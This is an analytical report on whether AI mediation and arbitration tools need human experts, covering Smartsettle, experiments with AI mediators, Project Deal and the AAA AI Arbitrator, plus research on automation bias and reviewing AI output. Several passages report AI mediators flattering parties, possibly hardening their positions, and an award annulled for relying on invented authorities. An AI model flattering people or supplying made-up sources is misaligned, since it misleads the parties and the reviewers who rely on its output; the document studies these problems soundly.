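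The simulation shows that the software can handle three parties with linked issues and private constraints, and that it can improve a package for the preferences entered. It provides very little evidence about the facilitator's work, because the parties were played by colleagues who knew the program, had no voters to answer to, and had little reason to lie about their preferences. Two of the four authors worked for the company that sells the software. Holt and colleagues also left out the stage at which an expert has most to do, asking the audience "to imagine" how the parties had built the form together and refined their preferences over many rounds.

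### What mediators say about the work

Garcia Ayala and colleagues' interviews with mediators are mostly about what that simulation left out. The mediators had between one and 38 years of experience and handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes. Sixteen practised in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers found three struggles that all the mediators shared.

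Much of a mediator's work is invisible to the parties. Mediators chase people by telephone, arrange meetings, research unfamiliar subjects such as soil analysis, and control their own feelings. One said she aims to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer". They also improvise, because American mediators typically get about 40 hours of training and real cases soon require more than it covers.

The third struggle is leading without authority. A business mediator described a lawyer who had come to posture rather than settle. The mediator could not send the lawyer away, so he focused on the chief executive and the finance chief, looking for the more reasonable of the two.

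The mediators had plenty of ideas for AI.

| Help wanted | Mediators, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Support during sessions that does not take over | 16 |
| Reality testing, such as estimates of a party's chances elsewhere | 16 |
| Live notes and suggested questions | 10 |
| Drafting agreements | 8 |
| Visual displays of positions and disputed points | 6 |
| Drafting agendas | 4 |

Drafting is the easiest of these to justify. One mediator said a complex agreement, such as one for a house that a couple will own together until they sell it or one buys the other out, can take her seven hours to draft.

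In response, Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched three AI systems and looked for what would go wrong, but did not build or test any of them. One would display the parties' positions and suggest terms within the range both might accept. With the posturing lawyer in the room, it would plot his extreme demand like any other, making the two sides appear further apart than they were. The mediator would have to leave the demand in or visibly take sides by removing it. An expert who enters figures into Smartsettle faces the same choice whenever a representative's demands differ from what the client wants.

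People also change their minds during mediation, often because the mediation is working. Software that treats their first answers as fixed may keep favoring positions that the mediator is trying to change, so someone has to notice the shift and update the weights. Garcia Ayala and colleagues expect AI to rearrange the mediators' three struggles without removing them, because a mediator who uses AI must also supervise, explain and sometimes defend it. Their prediction is based on imagined systems, but it fits the amount of explaining that Ana and Ben's three packages required.

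### Whose decision it is

Self-determination is the mediators' term for the principle that the parties decide whether and how to settle. Mediators disagree about how much they may say before the decision stops being the parties' own. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) lists facilitative, evaluative and transformative mediation among the common styles. A facilitative mediator helps the parties work out terms, an evaluative one also gives an opinion on the case or the terms, and a transformative one tries to improve how the parties deal with each other. An expert who runs negotiation software may intend to facilitate, but the software may still show a figure that looks like an opinion.

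One mediator interviewed had a case in which AI suggested a settlement number. The parties stayed close to that number, an effect called anchoring, and progress stalled. Mediators who prefer to facilitate would find this predictable. "The mediator's job is not to decide," one said, and a divorce mediator thought that pushing people towards agreement was overstepping. A nervous party will find it hard to refuse a number from a neutral person, or from a program that person chose.

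The argument for evaluating is that people can't decide well if they misjudge their position. A wife who expects 70 per cent from a court that usually awards 50 may turn down a good offer, and a mediator who knows this and keeps quiet does little to support her freedom to choose. Business and small-claims mediators are more willing to give direction, and six of the 21 offer recommendations near the end of the talks. Another mediator described a husband who "wanted the wife on the street", and pressed him until the couple reached an agreement the mediator considered fair.

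The divorce mediator who objected to pushing also wanted AI to tell overconfident parties their chances. "AI can do that. I can't do that," she said. This distinction seems too convenient, because she would still choose the program, when to use it, and which party needed to hear the answer. An expert who backs the program's estimate has evaluated the case, and calling the estimate the computer's opinion makes it harder for the party to dispute.

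An estimate of what a court would do fits better with the parties' self-determination than a recommended settlement does, because the parties still decide how to respond. The expert can ask both parties beforehand whether they want an estimate, and give it as a range with the facts that would change it. If Ana hears that a court would probably give her between 50 and 70 of her points, depending on the savings, she knows what to ask her lawyer. If she heard only a single figure of 60, she would have less to ask about and would be more likely to fixate on that number.

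Protecting the weaker party can override that party's decision. One divorce mediator takes cases with signs of domestic violence if the person affected clearly wants to go ahead. She described clients who knowingly give up things a court would award them because a long case would keep them married to the abuser. An expert who blocked such a settlement because the score was low would take away the client's choice. But a low score may also result from threats, and nobody can tell from the package. When Ana says she would sign anything to be out by summer, the expert has to find out in private what she thinks she is giving up and what she fears would happen if she refused.

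### Who pays the expert

The insurance case that Thiessen and Holt use to explain Smartsettle ONE, adapted from a real dispute, shows why it matters who hires the expert. An insurer has stopped paying a disabled person's benefits, and the past and future payments at stake are worth $97,289. The insurer sets up the case on its own Smartsettle platform, invites the claimant, and can automate its own moves.

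The claimant, who considers $40,000 to $60,000 an acceptable range, secretly drops from $55,000 to $48,000. The insurer secretly rises from $40,000 to $54,000. Any figure between 48 and 54 would now satisfy both, and the program favours whoever made the smaller last move. The claimant moved by 7 and the insurer by 14, so in thousands of dollars the settlement is

(7 × 48 + 14 × 54) / (7 + 14) = 52

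The claimant gets $52,000, which is $4,000 more than the lowest acceptable figure, and is "very pleased". The formula is even-handed and in this case helped the individual against the company. But it only split the $6,000 gap between the two secret bids, and the claimant's idea of an acceptable range mattered far more. Leaving legal costs aside, $52,000 is a good price for a claim worth $97,289 only if the chance of winning is below about 53 per cent.

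Thiessen and Holt say that the range may have come from a limited consultation with a lawyer or from AI that compares the claim with past ones. They acknowledge that the part of their technology that relies on past cases was still in development. They also tell insurers that the platform can reduce or eliminate lawyers' involvement and gives them a chance to settle claims for less than before. Some of that saving could come from shorter disputes, but some could come from claimants who don't know what their claims are worth.

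A facilitator trained by the vendor could still treat both sides fairly, and would probably know better than an outsider which figures the program fills in by default. Thiessen and Holt say that building the form takes the "artistic skills of a trained facilitator", which someone has to teach. But a facilitator trained by the vendor is less likely to tell the parties that the program doesn't suit their dispute. Payment can create a similar bias even without a link to the vendor. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that AI priced per agreement may favour quick closure and whichever party can decide fastest, and a human paid per settlement has the same incentive.

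Experts should therefore disclose vendor training before the parties consent, and the parties can reasonably accept it if both have a say in choosing the expert and the fee doesn't depend on a deal. Being hired by one side is more serious. An expert paid by the insurer can explain to the claimant how the bids work, but to find out whether $40,000 is too low, the claimant needs someone the insurer does not pay.

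## Whether disputes end better with a human expert

The claimant in the insurance case was very pleased with $52,000. An independent expert might have advised holding out for more, or might have called the figure generous and persuaded a reluctant claimant to take it. Even if the expert had not changed the outcome, the claimant could have questioned them, and blamed them if the figure turned out to be wrong.

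### Three meanings of "needed"

People who say an expert is needed may mean that the parties get better terms with one, that they are more likely to reach an agreement and keep it, or that a settlement isn't legitimate unless a person takes responsibility for it.

Better terms are hard to measure because researchers need to know what each party wants. They usually rely on points that the participants entered or the researchers assigned. By that measure, an expert who corrected Ana's mistake about the pension would appear to have made the settlement worse.

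Agreements are easier to count than good outcomes, but more agreements aren't always better, since a party should walk away from a package that is worse than its fallback. A signed agreement is also weak evidence that a couple won't be back in court a year later.

Experiments cannot fully establish whether a process is legitimate. Researchers can ask people whether they consider it legitimate, and designers should care about the answers. But parties might be content with a judge who secretly tossed a coin, and their approval would not make that acceptable. Surveys also cannot settle whether parties have a right to a person who understands the result and can answer for it.

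### A dispute over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and thinks the wrong one arrived, while the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a negative review of the other. The two sides had to settle the refund, both reviews and who, if anyone, would apologise. The sellers first spread 100 points over these issues. They could earn up to $3 extra for a deal that matched their points, and nothing extra if either side walked away.

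Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human one and some had an AI. Hale and Gratch built the AI mediator from two language models, a small one that decided when to step in and a larger one that wrote the messages. The human and AI mediators could see both sides' points and intervene after any message.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
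| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.53), and the groups were too small to rule out much. A rough 95 per cent interval for the gap between the AI and the human mediators runs from 30 percentage points in the AI's favour to 8 in the humans' favour.

The AI did better at calming people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before its interventions to 0.18 after them, while the human mediators produced no significant drop. However, another language model scored the emotions. Its scores correlated moderately with people's ratings of anger (0.58) but hardly at all with their ratings of sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03), and the measure of negative emotion combines all three.

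The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. In one message it proposed either returning the item for a full refund, with the buyer paying the postage, or a partial refund with both reviews updated. A human mediator told the parties only that without a refund "something else will have to be given up".

These suggestions may have helped. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better the disputes mediated by the AI did on joint points compared with those mediated by humans. This effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). A dispute that ended without a deal counted as zero points, so some of the advantage could come from reaching a deal at all rather than from better terms.

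The points were unstable. When the sellers stated their preferences again afterwards, the average rank correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.58. A seller who swapped their first issue with their second, and their third with their fourth, would have a correlation of 0.6. The sellers may have learned something during the dispute, or they may have answered carelessly the first time. Either way, a package that looks like a gain by the first set of points may not be one by the second.

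None of this shows that an AI outperforms an expert, because the human mediators were 50 crowd workers with a short page of instructions. Disputes failed slightly more often with them than with no mediator, so an untrained stranger may be of little use. GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute, with the same preferences each time, and 53 per cent of the disputes collapsed, compared with the usual rate of about one in five in this scenario. Part of the AI mediator's job was therefore to persuade another language model, and Hale and Gratch name the AI buyer as a primary limitation.

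Software has raised the agreement rate in a calmer setting. In *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010), 41 pairs of students negotiated a tobacco treaty between Britain and Zimbabwe. All 21 pairs with a mediating program reached a full agreement, compared with 15 of the 20 pairs without one, and the mediated pairs finished sooner. But both countries preferred a treaty to no treaty, and the researchers gave the students their preferences in writing. Nobody had to elicit those preferences, a task for which an expert might have been most useful.

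### Ten minutes with a professional

Professional mediators took part in an experiment by Bergen and Kraus (2026), described in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, but only to prepare people for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Eighteen talked to a professional mediator for eight to ten minutes. The other 20 talked to a system based on GPT-4o, in which separate modules predicted the student's preferences, held the conversation and reviewed each message before the student saw it.

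The AI was more accurate than the mediators about what the students wanted, with an error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. The students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups.

This result is evidence against the assumption that a person is better at elicitation. The comparison slightly favours the software, because one module only had to predict, while the mediators also had to hold a conversation. The predictions also covered emotional state and willingness to cooperate, so the error doesn't directly measure how well the software or the mediators would have set a weight. Still, these mediators misread their clients more than the software did, and a mediator who misreads a client is a poor source of weights.

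The AI also affirmed the student in 36.6 per cent of its messages, nearly twice the professionals' 18.9 per cent. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI raised their importance ratings for the three issues by an average of 0.20 on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to the professionals lowered theirs by 0.36. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as the first group's positions hardening and the second group's softening. The AI group also felt significantly better prepared to stay true to their principles, which fits that reading. But a student may rate quiet hours higher because the conversation revealed how much they matter, and a student who rates all three issues higher may be just as willing to trade one for another.

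Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent, and confidence in negotiating rose significantly. Trust in the mediator rose from 3.00 to 3.41, but this was not significant in a group that size. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether the new students' positions hardened, so it is unclear whether reducing the flattery also fixed the problem it may have caused.

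No student in either study went on to negotiate, so nobody knows whether better predictions would have led to better terms. Bergen and Kraus would keep the human mediator. Their system writes a report on each party for the mediator to read before the joint session, and they warn that such a report could misrepresent what the party wants.

### Statements that a group can endorse

The best-known contest between AI and human mediators involved political opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes down their view on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted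 rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. The members criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each one the group preferred. The other members chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the AI's statements clearer, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

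The AI's lead over the amateur human mediators was modest, and those mediators had no round of criticism and revision. Other results suggest that mediation mattered more than who provided it. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after they used the AI, but did not rise when members only read each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

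Endorsing a paragraph about the voting age is also much easier than signing a settlement, because nobody in these groups had to give up a pension or move out of a house.

Later writers have concentrated on legitimacy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's (2025) objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the free discussion Habermas had in mind. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that some groups may be much less willing than others to accept AI mediation, however good its statements are.

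The developers accept part of the criticism. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, write that a language model's opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces. They want designers to build principles of fairness into the system and monitor whether it follows them. Human moderators or other software must also gather the opinions before the developers' system starts work.

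The development of a new US formula for allocating donated kidneys complicates the claim that legitimacy requires an expert in every dispute. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the formula in public consultations. The process took 20 years and produced a ten-variable algorithm that patient groups and doctors widely praised. The people affected had helped to choose the rule, and that may have mattered more to them than having a person apply it. Ana and Ben had a little of the same influence because they chose their criterion before entering any points, while the couple who received amica's 45 per cent had none.

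### Agents that bargain for people

An agent that bargains in a party's place removes the mediator and much of the party's own involvement. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. People preferred the adviser (44 per cent) to the delegate (19 per cent), but the groups' joint gains rose significantly only when the delegate was available. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own proposals in every version. When users could alter or ignore its advice, they often did, and traded much as they would have without it.

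This result is the best evidence here against keeping a human in the loop, but the human was a party with no special training. An expert might have recognised the better proposals. The result also depends on the researchers being able to measure the gains, which is hard when a party's stated preferences may be mistaken.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests agents that bargain for firms, and avoids this difficulty by giving each agent a fixed payoff to pursue. A fixed payoff suits corporate purchasing better than divorce. The paper also cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025), who found that the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially depending on who had delegated it. The user's instructions still matter, and the user may need someone's help to write them.

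In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a one-week marketplace where Claude agents bought and sold real goods on behalf of its employees. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 people took part, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. No human approved the deals while the market was running. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that participants were broadly satisfied. Of the participants, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

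Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. Sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. Both differences were more than a tenth of the average deal, which was worth about $22. The people with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage, but an expert who knew the usual prices could have pointed it out. This hardly matters for a bag of ping-pong balls, but satisfaction would be an equally poor guide to whether a party had done well in a larger dispute.

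### The £2,000 claim

In February 2019, British news outlets reported that a "robot mediator" had settled a court case. A trainer was claiming about £2,000 in unpaid fees for a counselling course. The case had been in the online system for civil money claims for three months, telephone mediation had failed, and the court had set a hearing date. The parties then tried Smartsettle ONE and settled in less than an hour. According to the Law Gazette, Graham Ross, the mediator who introduced the parties to the program, said this was the first such settlement in a public court in England and Wales.

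Smartsettle ONE uses what Thiessen and Holt call visual blind bidding. Each party moves two flags along a bar that runs from zero to the amount claimed. The green flag marks an open offer, and the yellow flag marks a secret bid. The parties can move both flags as often as they like.

People still did much of the work. In infolaw's *Smart settlement*, Ross says the claimant asked him to set the program up. He briefly explained it to the parties and took them through one practice round. The claimant had doubted that the system was simple and that the other side would engage, and credited "being talked through the process". Ross told Legal Futures, in *Robot mediator settles first ever court case*, "I arranged for both sides to use it and they did." The parties then decided every bid themselves.

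Nobody seems to have advised either party on the strength of the claim, and neither had a lawyer. The claimant was "more than happy" with the result, but Ross doesn't give the figure, so we can't tell whether the terms were good. The case is evidence that blind bidding can produce an agreement where a telephone call did not, but the evidence is limited because the approaching hearing gave both parties a reason to settle, and because Ross, who offers the program for trial or licence, chose to publicise a success.

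Peter Holt of iCan Systems told Law360 that the company sells its program, Smartsettle ONE, as a product for mediators. The company does not present it as a replacement for people. Holt also said that when "knowledgeable people" set the range, the parties have already taken the first step. If the bids stay too far apart, three neutral people can each enter a figure they consider fair. The program takes the middle figure and sets the settlement between it and the closer party's bid.

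### The comparison nobody made

None of these experiments compares software alone with the same software plus a trained expert. Hale and Gratch's human mediators were novices who worked without software, and Bergen and Kraus's professionals mediated in place of the AI. Bergen and Kraus plan to study whether their system's reports help a human mediator in the joint session.

In an earlier study, Hale, Gratch and colleagues come closer to answering this question. They report that human mediators achieved better outcomes when their interventions more closely matched those a language model later suggested for the same dispute. Mediators might therefore do better with the model's advice, but it is equally possible that good mediators and good models both step in at sensible moments, in which case good mediators would gain little from the advice.

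A proper trial would assign disputes at random to software alone or to software with a trained mediator. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the impasse rate from 50 to 40 per cent, it would need nearly 400 disputes in each group, about seven times as many as Hale and Gratch had. It would also need a fair way to judge the terms. After the settlement, the researchers could explain every item to the parties, ask them to assign points again and use those points to score the package. They could plant a mistake like Ana's in some cases and count how many each group caught, since an expert's presence doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch it. A year later, they could ask whether the parties had kept to the agreement.

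### What follows for different disputes

The case for software alone is strongest when the only issue is a sum of money and both parties know roughly what the claim is worth. Even then, some services provide a human mediator as a backup. Legal Futures' *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service* describes Simply Resolved, a British service where each party pays £25 to bid through a chatbot called Molly. If bidding fails, a human mediator contacts them within 48 hours. The service had completed only one full mediation at the time of the article, so its results can't show whether the arrangement works.

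Bringing in a mediator only when the bidding fails is a sensible way to save mediators' time, but claimants who don't know what their claims are worth are at greater risk when the bidding succeeds. They need advice before the first bid, and could get it from a lawyer or an advice service without paying for a mediator.

An AI that suggests trade-offs may well be more useful than an untrained mediator in disputes with several issues, but it is unknown whether it is more useful than a trained one. The more elaborate programs need someone with training anyway. Ross says that Smartsettle Infinity, the version for many issues and parties, is complex and requires considerable training, and he recommends it to mediators who fear that software will replace them.

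Family disputes are the least like anything these researchers tested. No participant had children to consider, feared the other party or risked losing a home. In such disputes, a rise in agreements would not clearly be an improvement, because a frightened spouse may agree quickly. No experimental evidence supports leaving a couple like that to use a program without a human expert.

Many couples get little preparation even when they have a mediator. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators by Wissler and Hinshaw (2022), which found that 61 per cent skipped substantive discussions before the first session in family cases, compared with 34 per cent in civil ones. An AI interview could fill that gap without replacing the mediator, who would have to check the AI's report with each spouse in private and ask about the demands it had politely left unquestioned.

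## Why experts miss errors, and which checks help

Suppose an AI interviews Ana before her first session and wrongly reports to the mediator that she cares little about the pension. The mediator checks the report by raising the pension with Ana. She shrugs, which seems to confirm the report, so the mediator misses the mistake.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that automation researchers distinguish. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as the mediator does when he or she accepts the report on Ana. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the software did not flag, as an expert does who asks only about the items a program marks as doubtful and so never reaches the pension.

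### How often experts follow bad advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts for automation bias in pathology. The experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's advice and could revise their answers. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. The switch corrected a wrong answer in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

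The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Among experts who had the right answer and received wrong advice, the share who followed it must have been higher. The experts had also made their own estimates first, which is supposed to protect against automation bias.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a much larger randomised experiment, in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting Ana's points takes a lot of effort, because the expert must run the program again and explain the new package to Ben.

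Experts may resist automation bias better when the task is part of their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, and the few studies that did find bias in such specialists found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier studies had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. A mediator does have that incentive, although specialists may also be more careful in an experiment than in routine casework.

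Ben Green is far more pessimistic. In experiments he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, lay people who used risk scores to make predictions about defendants and borrowers judged the scores' accuracy poorly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm, as EU law now does for some AI systems. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot do this reliably. He adds that such policies can make matters worse by giving governments a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and making vendors less accountable.

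The survey and Green disagree less than they seem to. The survey's count covers only whether people rely too much on the software. Green also asks whether they correct its biases and inflexibility, and a reviewer can fail at that by overriding good advice. His evidence leaves open that a specialist with time and documents could do well, but it does mean that an institution cannot assume its reviewers catch errors just because it has appointed them.

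### Practice, time, documents and money

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, return to a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A mediator who has questioned hundreds of couples about their pensions learns to recognise when someone has looked only at the balance. After two years of editing AI summaries, that mediator may be slower to notice. Using a language model can also hide this loss of skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people given fluent help felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

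Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions and keep asking for permission. These users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorise an action. A settlement package is somewhere in between, because the expert has only one document to read but two people are waiting for the answer.

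In the pathology experiment, experts abandoned correct answers about 7 per cent of the time with or without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates ended up further from the truth. Distraction may matter as much as time pressure. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to attend to. A mediator in a joint session has to follow two upset people as well as the screen.

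Even an expert with plenty of time needs something to check the recommendation against, and the software's explanation may not help. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reviews the evidence. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same with language models, but people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. So a link to the pension statement, next to Ana's 20 points, would help the expert much more than a sentence explaining that she prefers assets she can spend now.

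Experts also have incentives to agree with the software. An institution that bought it to save time loses some of that time whenever an expert rejects a recommendation. An expert who rejects a good package has to defend the delay alone, but can blame the program after approving a bad one. The experiments above did not directly test whether these incentives affect reviews, although extra effort was enough to reduce corrections in the largest one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that institutions drop output targets for reviewers and keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review.

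### A thousand recommendations

An invented example shows why it is hard to judge how well a reviewer is doing. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Wrong recommendations | Sound recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Reviewer approves | 20 | 855 | 875 |
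| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches 30 errors, misses 20 and rejects 95 good recommendations. The error rate among approved recommendations falls from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. But three out of four rejections are mistakes, so the program's owner may conclude that the reviewer is a nuisance.

Counting correct decisions is a misleading way to compare reviewers because it treats every mistake equally. By that measure, a colleague who approves everything without reading it does better than the careful reviewer, with 950 correct decisions out of 1,000 against 885. But if a mistaken rejection leads to an hour of rework and a missed error loses somebody a pension, the careful reviewer is worth having. Leaving the reviewer's pay aside, the review breaks even when a missed error does a little more than three times as much harm as a mistaken rejection (95 mistaken rejections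 divided by 30 caught errors).

If the program improves so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer catches 6, misses 4 and rejects 99 sound ones, or more than 16 for each error caught. Better software therefore makes review look more wasteful. It also gives the reviewer fewer errors to learn from, so the catch rate will probably fall below 60 per cent.

### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

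The American Arbitration Association has described one such review process in detail. In November 2025, the association and its international division, the ICDR, introduced the AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes. The system decides disputes rather than negotiating them, but its human arbitrators, like experts reviewing a proposed package, must find the errors in a plausible draft.

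The association trained the system on more than 1,500 past awards. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the system handles claims of up to $25,000 using documents alone, and only if both parties opt in.

In a hypothetical case, a tiler claims $18,000 for extra work. The contract requires written notice of any extra work within ten days, and the tiler says an email from the building site was the notice.

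First, the AI summarises each party's submissions and then the whole case, including a timeline, and the parties can correct the summaries. If the summary leaves out the email, the tiler will almost certainly notice. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not adequately understand their evidence or arguments. Here they can object before the decision. This review is probably the best check in the process for errors about the record, because the parties know the facts and have money at stake. It works less well for errors that neither party recognises as important, such as a wrong date on the email.

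Second, the human arbitrator reads the summaries with the parties' comments, edits the AI's list of key issues, and confirms the structure of the analysis. An experienced construction lawyer might see that an issue is missing, such as whether the builder gave up the right to insist on notice by paying for earlier extras without it.

Third, the AI analyses each issue, the arbitrator can comment on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award. Suppose the AI treats the tiler's email as too vague to count as notice. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* confirms that the parties never see the analysis or the draft, so the tiler cannot object. The arbitrator can catch the error only by reading the email itself instead of relying on the summary. The arbitrator must also check the legal authorities, because a Quebec court has annulled an award that relied on invented ones.

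Finally, the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs it. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties then have ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator could correct an award of $18,000 mistyped as $1,800, but could not reconsider the email. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), law professor David Horton says that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning either. The arbitrator's review of the draft is therefore the last check for most errors of judgement.

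The conditions for that review are not ideal. The award is due five business days after the parties finish commenting on the summaries. The rules also limit the arbitrator to the arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions, so an arbitrator who suspects that the builder answered the email has no obvious way to ask for the reply. The arbitrator also learns about the case through the AI's summaries. Omer Er, a lawyer who contributed to Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, observes that the work shifts from deciding the case from scratch to assessing a machine's reasoning.

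### What the association has published

The association reports cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and says cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, it has also projected that a case which usually takes 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45. The projection doesn't match the reported time saving, because going from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second would be a reduction of about 44 per cent.

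The association's rules, its answers to common questions and its later statements contain no comparable figures on quality, such as how often human arbitrators change a draft, how often the drafts are wrong, or how the awards compare with those that arbitrators write unaided. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin describes how he and other construction lawyers tested the system's outputs during 2025 and saw the developers act on their comments week after week. This is useful testimony about how the system was developed, but Pipkin sits on the association's panel of arbitrators and gives no error counts.

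In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter of the project acknowledges the suspicion that arbitrators will rubber-stamp the drafts. The supporter replies, "I prefer not to be cynical", and hopes that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they are part of an important experiment. They may well be vigilant for the first few dozen cases, but approval fatigue is most likely when they review a long series of similar, mostly sound drafts. The association plans to move next into disputes between insurers and healthcare providers, which the National Law Review considers suitable partly because there are so many of them.

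The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2026) states that "speed alone is not the measure of success". The association holds both the drafts and the final awards, so it could count the changes. A revision rate would be a start, but it would be hard to interpret alone, because a reviewer who rejected 125 recommendations at random would have the same 12.5 per cent rejection rate as the reviewer in the invented example. A better test would give the same closed files to arbitrators working with and without the AI, and ask other arbitrators to assess the awards without knowing which ones involved the AI.

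### Judging before seeing the output

*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that people rely less on an AI's wrong answers if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. The pathology results show that this does not eliminate over-reliance. Deciding first also means doing part of the work twice, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. An institution that chooses software by user satisfaction may therefore choose the version in which experts miss more errors.

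This check fits naturally into the AI Arbitrator's process when arbitrators confirm the list of issues. They could write a tentative answer to each one before the AI produces its analysis. An arbitrator who has written that the email probably counts as notice will at least reread a draft that concludes the opposite.

An expert in a negotiation cannot work out the best package in advance, but can write down which results would be surprising. Before running the program for Ana and Ben, the expert might note that any package that leaves one of them without a pension needs an explanation. The program's first package does leave one of them without a pension, so the expert can flag it immediately.

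### Planted errors

An institution can also insert known errors into the software's output and count how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest giving reviewers who miss the errors a break, a different task or more training. The invented example assumed a catch rate of 60 per cent, but in real cases nobody knows the rate, and this test is the most direct way to estimate it.

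Estimating a reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent, but 100 planted errors are a lot of extra work for someone with five days per case. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots every swapped digit may still miss that a party has misunderstood what she owns.

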